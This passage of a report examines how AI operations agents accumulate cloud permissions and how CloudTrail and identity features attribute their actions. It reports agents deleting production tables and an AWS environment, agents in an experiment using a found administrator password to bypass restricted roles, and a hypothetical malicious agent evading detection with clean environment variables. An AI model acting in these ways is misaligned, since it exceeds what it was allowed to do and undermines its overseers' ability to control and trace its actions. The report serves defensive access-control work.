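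The true number could also be higher than 59. Halamish and Tokarev assign 65 incidents to a separate class for deleted data and code, and say that in almost all of them the agent had access to a command line or code repository and could destroy things without asking first. Some of those agents must have had more access than they needed. The three main classes add up to 218, not 188, so some cases may be in more than one. Halamish and Tokarev sorted the reports by prompting an AI model, then reviewed the results by hand.

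They list controls in order of how often the cases lacked them, with approval for irreversible actions first and limiting an agent to its user's permissions second. Their collection also includes Kiro's deletion of the AWS environment, which the second control would not have stopped because Kiro was using an engineer's own permissions.

Halamish and Tokarev believe that companies rarely report poor access control when nothing has visibly gone wrong. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes one such case, in which developers had switched off approvals for coding agents that could reach production databases, and two of the agents deleted tables there. The agents could have deleted other tables just as easily, but the two they did delete were temporary and the developers meant to rebuild them, so the organisation recorded no security incident.

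### The objection that agents need room to work

An engineer might reply that strict least privilege defeats the purpose of an operations agent. If a team could list every permission a future repair will need, it would understand the fault well enough to script the repair. The agent is most useful when something unforeseen breaks, which is also when a narrow role is most likely to deny it a permission it needs and so prolong the outage.

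The experiment by Kaya and colleagues supports part of this objection. Restricting the identity did little harm on simple, predictable tasks, where success fell by at most nine percentage points. (On Kafka, MongoDB and Valkey, the agents did so badly anyway that no drop could have shown up.) But the restricted identity couldn't make the requested change to the orders data, and agents used the administrator's password most often on that task. A narrow role may therefore encourage an agent to bypass its restrictions if it has no legitimate way to get more access.

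The objection is a good argument for letting an agent obtain broad access when it needs it. It is a much weaker argument for leaving that access in place between incidents. Parkinson and colleagues build on this difference in their proposal for elastic least privilege, which works as follows:

1. The agent has a small baseline of permissions at all times.
2. If it needs more, it asks a separate program, the issuer, for permissions within an envelope that the agent's owner has set in advance.
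3. The issuer refuses any request that would complete a forbidden combination, called a ceiling. In the paper's example, no session may combine untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send data out or change things. A session that has read sensitive data counts as having it until the session ends, even if the agent gives up the permission.
4. The issuer lends the other permissions for a limited time, such as 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing, and charges for every minute. The agent can see the price and return a permission early.
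5. When the loan expires or the budget runs out, the agent goes back to its baseline. The budget refills over time.

The price per minute is

$$\rho = \frac{1}{1-\phi}\sum_g h_g\, w_g.$$

Here $w_g$ is the power of each borrowed permission (1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration), and $\phi$ is the share of the forbidden combination that the session already has. The factor $h_g$ starts at 1 and rises if the agent has made many recent requests.

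In the paper's example, a coding agent must repair a failed build. It has already read public comments, which are untrusted input, so $\phi = 1/3$ and borrowing read access costs 1.5 units a minute. Write access would raise $\phi$ to $2/3$, so reading and writing together would cost $3 \times (1 + 3) = 12$ units a minute. An agent that reads for six minutes and borrows write access only for the last six spends 93 units, including a small surcharge for the second request. Borrowing both for 20 minutes from the start would cost 240 units.

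Parkinson and colleagues have not tested this with a working agent. They ran a short simulation with numbers chosen to make the behaviour visible, and they say it isn't an empirical result. Whether a language model would save its budget or ignore the prices remains open. They propose an experiment comparing agents given no prices, an instruction to prefer low privilege, visible prices only, or prices and an enforced budget.

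The design has guarantees that don't depend on the model's behaviour. The total of borrowed power multiplied by time can't exceed the starting budget plus refills and any extra that the owner approves. In the example, a budget of 600 units and a refill of 5 a minute allow 7,800 units a day. Holding one write permission around the clock uses 4,320, so the limit alone would allow it, though risky sessions and repeated requests use up the budget faster, which makes it more difficult. A time limit also does little to prevent a deletion that takes seconds, so Parkinson and colleagues recommend forbidding irreversible actions or requiring approval for each one.

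An operations agent would need an exception to the example's ceiling for much of its ordinary work. Logs often contain both customers' data and text written by outsiders, and a repair changes the system. An agent that read such logs and then made the repair would therefore complete the forbidden combination. An organisation could choose a looser ceiling, but it would lose some protection against planted instructions.

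A long outage could also exhaust the budget when the agent most needs access. The owner can approve more, but then has to judge the request under the same pressure as an engineer facing an access-denied error. The guarantees also hold only if every route to a resource goes through the issuer. An agent that finds an administrator's password in a table can use it without drawing on the budget.

Permission drift could also return through the baseline. If an agent borrows the same permission in enough of its recent tasks, the system proposes adding it permanently. The owner must approve each addition, and the system proposes removing baseline permissions that go unused. But Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that a series of reasonable additions can still leave an agent with too much access.

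### Binding tools to identities

Microsoft's guidance from July 2026 relies on simpler controls that teams can already use. Like AWS, Microsoft warns that read-only roles tend to grow because teams that want an agent to fix the problems it finds grant more write access than they intended instead of redesigning the role.

To prevent this, Microsoft recommends giving each agent its own identity with a named owner and building its roles around small tasks. Reading and writing should use different roles or tools, and extra access should expire when the work is done. Microsoft also recommends limiting each identity to a fixed list of approved tools, which it calls tool binding. The shop's agent might have one tool that reads logs and another that rolls back a named function, but none that deletes a database.

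Tool binding limits the requests an agent can make, while IAM limits the actions the cloud allows under the agent's identity. Tool binding won't stop someone who steals the agent's credential and calls the cloud directly. It also does little if one of the tools is a general command line, as in Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent. Microsoft therefore wants every service behind a tool to check the agent's identity, role and scope again on each call.

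Microsoft offers no measurements of how well this works. For the shop's agent, it could mean replacing the role of 43 permissions with four roles of 18, 8, 6 and 11, so that the agent has no more permissions than its role or its task requires. This is easy for the weekly report, because the team knows in advance which role the agent needs. When an alarm goes off, the agent can start with the 18 permissions for finding the cause, but someone or something still has to decide which role it gets for a repair that none of the four covers.

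## What the accumulated permissions do to attribution

Four narrow roles would also make the shop's logs easier to read, because each role's name would show which job the agent was doing, whereas the name of a role that covers everything shows much less. Permission drift therefore affects attribution, which means identifying the agent, session and person behind a logged action.

Suppose the shop's orders table disappears at 3:12 one morning. The team may have four questions, and the answers could look like this:

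| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Which identity acted? | The role `ops-shared` |
| Which agent session was it? | The second investigation that the agent began that night |
| On whose request? | Priya, an engineer, had asked the agent to free some disk space |
| Who granted the permission? | Tom, another engineer, attached a policy during an outage in June |

A log may contain enough information to answer one of these questions but not the others. For an operations agent, the question about the request sometimes has no good answer, because an alarm can start the agent without anyone requesting anything.

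### Fifteen candidates for one deletion

Suppose twelve engineers and three agents share the role `ops-shared`, and one of them deletes a table. The CloudTrail entry for the deletion names the role, which leaves fifteen candidates. If any engineer can also instruct any agent, there are 51 possible explanations: an engineer deleted the table personally (12), an agent deleted it at an engineer's request (36), or an agent deleted it after an alarm (3).

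AWS describes the same difficulty with human users. If a request comes from a role called BusinessAnalytics, finding out which user made it takes additional work.

Tracing the deletion mostly means matching keys. The entry for the deletion contains the ID of a temporary access key, and an earlier entry shows who received that key by taking on the role. If the earlier entry leads to Priya's login, the candidates are Priya and any agent that was using her login on her laptop. If an AWS service took on the role to run an agent, the log may not identify the agent, since AWS says these calls lead back to the originating service or to the user's account. If all fifteen copy their credentials from the same file, the key doesn't distinguish between them.

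### How drift adds candidates

Engineers reuse broad roles because they already work. An engineer setting up a fourth agent can write a policy for it and spend the afternoon fixing access-denied errors, or can give it the `ops-shared` role and start at once.

Suppose a role has a share $p$ of all the permissions that the company's tasks require, and a new task needs $k$ of them at random. The role is then sufficient with a probability of about

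$$p^k.$$

If a task needs three permissions chosen at random, a role with 20% of all permissions can perform it less than 1% of the time, and a role with 90% can perform it 73% of the time. These figures are only illustrative, because real tasks need related permissions. But every grant makes the role useful to someone else, and each new user is another possible source of any action taken under that role.

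Drift also increases the number of identities that could have performed a given action. Let $n_r$ be the number of people and agents that use role $r$, and $G_r$ the role's permissions. If nobody uses two roles, the number who could have performed action $a$ is

$$N(a) = \sum_{r\,:\,a \in G_r} n_r.$$

This number matters mainly when no log entry shows which role was used, as with reads of stored files, which CloudTrail's built-in history doesn't record. Suppose a payroll file turns up on a public website. If only the payroll role can read the file, and two people use that role, the company has two people to ask. If someone has since given `s3:*` on every bucket to `ops-shared`, and a similar wildcard to a deployment role with eight users, the company has 25 people to ask.

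The same wildcard can put the log at risk. Customers who want to keep CloudTrail records longer usually store them in an S3 bucket, and an agent that can delete any file in any bucket can delete those records too, unless something else blocks it.

### Who granted the permission

AWS says CloudTrail logs all authenticated requests to IAM, so when Tom attached a policy to the role, his request produced its own log entry. KuppingerCole's *Delegated Authority, Trust & Accountability* (2026), a conference talk description, asserts that every agent log shows what happened and none shows who allowed it, which is too strong a claim for AWS.

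That entry is hard to find and interpret. The record of the deletion doesn't show which policy allowed it, and after a year of drift, several policies may have. The grant behind a November deletion may also be too old to appear in the built-in history, which covers only 90 days. If Tom attached the policy while working under `ops-shared`, there are also fifteen candidates for who made the grant.

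When a role gains a permission through a wildcard or a change to a managed policy, no one has granted that permission individually. The closest there is to a grantor is the engineer who attached the wildcard or managed policy to the role, perhaps years before the action existed.

Even a complete entry for the grant leaves out the reason. It shows that Tom attached a policy at 2:40 on a June night, but not that he meant it to last only until morning. A ticket or a comment in the infrastructure code could record this, but engineers are least likely to write one during an outage.

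### Shared identities and broad permissions are different faults

A team can have shared roles without overbroad permissions, or the reverse. If fifteen users share a role that can only read one dashboard, the team won't know who read it, but little can go wrong. A single agent with AdministratorAccess under its own role could delete everything, and the log would show which agent did it.

AWS separates attribution from least privilege in a table that ranks how maturely companies manage agents' access. At the lowest level, agents and people share some roles and permissions, permissions are broad, and the logs don't clearly distinguish agents' actions from people's. At the next level, each agent has its own role and CloudTrail logs its activity separately, but drift is still common, so a company may have greatly improved attribution while doing very little for least privilege.

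The two faults often arise together because each makes the other more likely. A broad role attracts users, and a role with many users has to be broad enough for the user who needs the most access. Teleport describes this problem in AgentCore's gateway, which passes agents' calls to tools. By default, the gateway doesn't pass the user's identity to the tool, so all users run under one IAM role. The company can either give that role too many permissions or stop its most advanced users from working. The log records that a service role listed the storage buckets, but not which user it acted for.

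### The fields of a CloudTrail record

CloudTrail has several fields that can be used to distinguish the users of a role. This record is a shortened version of one that Steele published on 1 December 2026, with a sample account number. The logged request is harmless and only looks up the caller's identity in AWS.

```json
{
  "userIdentity": {
    "type": "AssumedRole",
    "arn": "arn:aws:sts::111122223333:assumed-role/agent-creds-demo/aidan@amp",
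    "sessionContext": {
      "sessionIssuer": {"type": "Role", "userName": "agent-creds-demo"}
    },
    "onBehalfOf": {"subject": "aidan", "subjectType": "user"},
    "transactionContext": {
      "IdentityProvider": {
        "agent": "amp",
        "agent_session": "T-01a23088",
        "agent_evidence": "env"
      }
    }
  },
  "eventName": "GetCallerIdentity"
}
```

The role, `agent-creds-demo`, appears under `sessionIssuer` and again inside the long identifier above it. AWS fills in this value, so an agent can't misstate it.

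The last part of the identifier, `aidan@amp`, is the session name. Here it helpfully combines a person's name with that of Amp, a coding agent. But the program that assumes the role normally sets the session name, and unless a policy restricts it, the name could be "session1". The name can also change partway through a job. In AWS's *How to relate IAM role activity to corporate identity*, a user assumes one role under the name "Session_Name", then uses that role to assume a second under the name "Session_Name_Two". Searching only for the first session name will miss everything the user did under the second role.

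AWS introduced another field in 2021, the source identity, to solve this problem. Steele's record doesn't have one. A source identity is text, such as a user name, that the caller supplies when taking on a role. It can't change for the rest of the session, and it carries over if the session takes on another role. Before this, according to AWS, administrators who wanted to trace a role's activity to a user had to combine several cloud services to compare access keys across logs.

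A role's trust policy can require a source identity, and a condition can require that it match the caller's user name. Without such a condition, the caller can enter any value. In AWS's sample records the value is "Admin", which doesn't identify a particular person.

Introducing source identities can also cause new access-denied errors. AWS's *Monitor and control actions taken with assumed roles* warns that once a company's sign-in system passes a source identity, the trust policy of every role connected to that system must allow it, or nobody can assume the role through that system. The right fix is to add one narrow permission to each role, but an engineer who doesn't recognise the error may try a broader permission.

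The field suits people better than agents. It holds one value, so a company has to record either the agent or the person, or invent a format for both. Because the value can't change during a session, an agent that serves Priya and then Tom in the same session would log Tom's work under Priya's name, so it needs a new session for each request.

### The user behind the session

The `onBehalfOf` field is meant to identify the person using the application. AWS fills it in through trusted identity propagation, in which an application passes along proof of who its user is when it assumes a role. The application still acts under the role, but every request also includes the user's identity.

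In the original version, the identity comes from IAM Identity Center, AWS's service for signing in employees, so the record contains a long user ID that someone has to look up in the company's directory. Steele's record has a readable name because a newer version of the mechanism accepts identities from other providers, and he built his own provider.

AWS's *Identity-enhanced IAM role sessions* cautions that not all AWS services log the field that identifies the user behind a request. In an earlier announcement, AWS (2024) said that all services using version 1.09 or later of CloudTrail's event format log it. An investigator can therefore check the version before concluding that a request had no user behind it.

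A name in this field doesn't prove that the person could have made the change without the agent. Some services use the person's identity to decide whether to allow a request, but AWS notes that others disregard it and check only the role. In those services, if Priya has no permission to delete tables but the agent's role does, the deletion succeeds, and the log shows that the agent made it on her behalf.

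The remaining field, `transactionContext`, holds further details that the company's own identity provider has vouched for. In Steele's record, these are the agent, its session and the kind of evidence that an agent was present.

When an outside company's product acts through temporary delegated access that a customer has given the company, the record includes an `invokedByDelegate` field with the company's account number, according to AWS's *CloudTrail*. This separates the company's actions from the customer's, but it doesn't identify which of the company's agents or employees acted.

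CloudTrail also omits some failures. If an agent tries to assume a role in another account and AWS denies the request, AWS says the other account's log has no entry for the attempt. The team that owns that account therefore can't tell from its own log that an agent tried to gain access.

### How Steele's demonstration identifies an agent

Steele wanted to tell an engineer's own requests from those of an agent on the engineer's laptop, the situation in which the two most easily share a login. His demonstration works as follows:

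1. A program on the laptop supplies credentials when a tool needs to call AWS. It first looks at the environment variables, which are settings that a program hands to the programs it starts. Coding agents leave their names and session numbers there. Claude Code, for example, sets one called `CLAUDE_CODE_SESSION_ID`.
2. The program sends what it found to Steele's identity provider. A feature of macOS 27 called App Attest proves that the message came from an unaltered copy of the program, so an agent can't send a false answer in its place.
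3. The identity provider issues a signed token that names the person, the agent, the agent's session and the laptop.
4. AWS accepts the token in exchange for temporary credentials, and CloudTrail includes the details in its records.

If a storage bucket goes missing, a session number in the log is much more useful than a role name, because an engineer can use it to open the agent's conversation and read what someone had asked the agent to do.

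Steele cautions that the agent detection is "best-effort". A malicious agent could start a tool with clean environment variables and detach it from the agent's own process, leaving nothing to detect. App Attest doesn't prevent this, because it proves which program sent the answer, not that the answer is right. He designed the demonstration to improve operations, not to lock anything down. He also says an AI wrote all the code and he hasn't reviewed it closely.

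The errors run in one direction, since a request from an undetected agent looks like the engineer's own. Suppose agents make a share $a$ of all requests and the program detects a share $s$ of those. Among the records that don't mention an agent, the share that came from one is

$$\frac{a(1-s)}{a(1-s) + (1-a)}.$$

If agents make half the requests and the program detects 90% of those, 9% of the records that appear to be human come from agents. If agents make 90% of the requests, this rises to 47%. As agents do more of the work, a record that doesn't name an agent therefore becomes weaker evidence that the engineer made the request. A record that names an agent is still good evidence that the agent was involved.

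Steele points out that a company could also use the details in its policies, letting a person read certain files but refusing the same request from an agent. This would reduce the excess permissions an agent gets from an engineer's login. But an agent that escapes detection would still get the engineer's full access, so the rule works better for ordinary agents than hostile ones.

### Tokens that carry both names

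When an agent runs in the cloud, there is no engineer's laptop to inspect. The agent often works for someone who has signed in to an application, and it receives that person's token. Its requests to another service identify only the person if it forwards this token, and only the agent if it uses its own credentials.

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore has offered an alternative since 30 April 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity now supports On-Behalf-Of (OBO) token exchange* (2026). Suppose Priya asks an agent to look through the company's deployment tickets:

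1. Priya signs in, and the agent receives an access token that represents her.
2. AgentCore exchanges this for a new token with a narrower scope. The new token is meant for the ticket system and carries both Priya's identity and the agent's.
3. The agent presents the new token, and the ticket system can check and log both names.

Priya no longer has to consent again for each system the agent uses. *Amazon Cognito Adds Token Exchange, So Agents Stop Forwarding User Tokens* reports that the token exchange Cognito introduced in November follows a public standard, RFC 8693. That standard has a field for the person a token is about and an optional field for whoever is acting on that person's behalf.

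Whether both names are logged depends on the service that receives the token. This method works for requests that engineers type into a chat, but not for investigations that alarms start, because an alarm has no access token to exchange. Those investigations need another record of what started them, such as the alarm's ID.

AWS has built a similar arrangement for agents that operate office software on a virtual desktop. 최 (2026), in *'누구 대신 일했나' 남긴다⋯AWS, 기업용 AI 에이전트에 업무 과정 기록 기능 도입*, describes how AWS authenticates the employee and the agent separately and records both. The system also captures the screen just before each action and compiles the screenshots into a video with a written report. But the agent signs in with the employee's existing permissions, so it could still do something its task never required, and an auditor would see this in detail in the recording.

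### What AWS announced as IAM for agents

AWS already creates a separate identity for each agent that a customer deploys on AgentCore's runtime, according to its documentation. On 1 December 2026, at its re:Invent conference, AWS announced a broader feature called IAM for agents. The feature is meant to give every agent and sub-agent a verifiable identity with its own credentials, according to KBY Technologies, which relied on Amazon's briefing and IT Pro's coverage of the keynote.

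A day later, KBY Technologies wrote that AWS had given no price or general release date, and that it was still unclear how the new identities would relate to the IAM roles customers already use.

AWS has since published documentation, and 林 reported more details of the mechanism on 5 December. AWS's token service compares a program's actual running environment with a template, then issues a short-lived identity that follows SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying software. The preview works with AgentCore and Amazon EKS, a service for running programs in containers. A company can manage the identities centrally across its accounts. Its organisation ID becomes part of the resource names, which should help auditors trace them.

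The preview is free, and 林 gives no release date or post-preview price. 林 also doesn't explain whether an agent's new identity replaces its role or is used alongside it. Neither account makes clear whether a log entry would also name the person behind the agent.

Separate identities would at least let the shop distinguish the three agents from one another and from the twelve engineers. It is less certain that they would limit the agents' permissions. KBY Technologies warns that an agent under a broad role has that role's access whatever its identity is called. AWS says it aims for an agent to have no more access than the person it works for, but the agent could still have the excess access that comes with an engineer's role.

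*Agents at the center* (Albertson, 2026) quotes Neha Rungta, a director in AWS's identity group: "An agent should pick its plan, but definitely not its permissions." That is a good rule, but it still allows an engineer to attach AdministratorAccess to a properly identified agent.

### How many organisations can audit their agents

*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Of these, 84% said they had visibility into how AI systems access data and systems, but only 49% could see and audit every action an agent takes. Illumio, which sells software to contain attacks, appears to have produced the survey, since one of its vice presidents interprets the results in the article.

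The two figures don't contradict each other, because a company can know in general what its agents do and still miss some actions, and "every action" is a high standard. But the 49% reflects what managers believe about their own systems, and they can easily say yes without having tried. A company that logs every action under `ops-shared` could honestly count itself among the 49% and still have fifteen possible sources for a single deletion.

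The team could learn more by picking ten changes from last month's log and timing how long it takes to name the agent session behind each change, the person who asked for it and the person who granted the permission. This would take a few hours and show which of the four questions the team can't answer from the company's logs.

The same survey suggests why drift and weak auditing occur together. When asked for their two main controls on AI, only a quarter of respondents chose explicitly defining what an agent may do, making it the least common choice. Illumio's Raghu Nandakumara told Zorz that companies plan to restrict an agent once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes".

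### Who is responsible for a logged action

Suppose the shop's log is as good as current tools allow. It records that the agent deleted the orders table on Priya's behalf in its second session of the night, and the team has found the entry for Tom's grant in June. Priya had asked for disk space and never mentioned the table. Tom had granted the permission for a repair that needed it. The platform team, which could have removed the permission in July, and the manager who let the agent work at night without approvals also contributed, but neither appears in the log.

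More precise records wouldn't have settled the dispute over what to blame for the Cost Explorer interruption either.

Nandakumara argues that the business leader who approved an agent's use should own the outcome, while the head of security should own the controls, including what the agent can access. He also says that in financial services, regulators in Britain and Australia already expect a named person to be accountable for what AI does. Naming someone in advance is sensible, especially as missing owners are one reason leftover grants are not removed. But as permissions accumulate, the agent's access can grow beyond what the leader approved. The leader may have approved an agent that reads logs and never been asked again when it gained the right to delete tables.

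A vendor can help cause an agent's mistakes. At PocketOS, the cloud provider had issued a token with far more power than its customer knew about. Nandakumara also says the vendor never answers for an agent's mistakes, which may be how courts see it but is too simple as an account of causes.

`ops-shared` will still be able to delete tables whatever the shop decides about Priya and Tom. To fix that, an engineer has to change the role's policy and know which of the fifteen users still need the permission.
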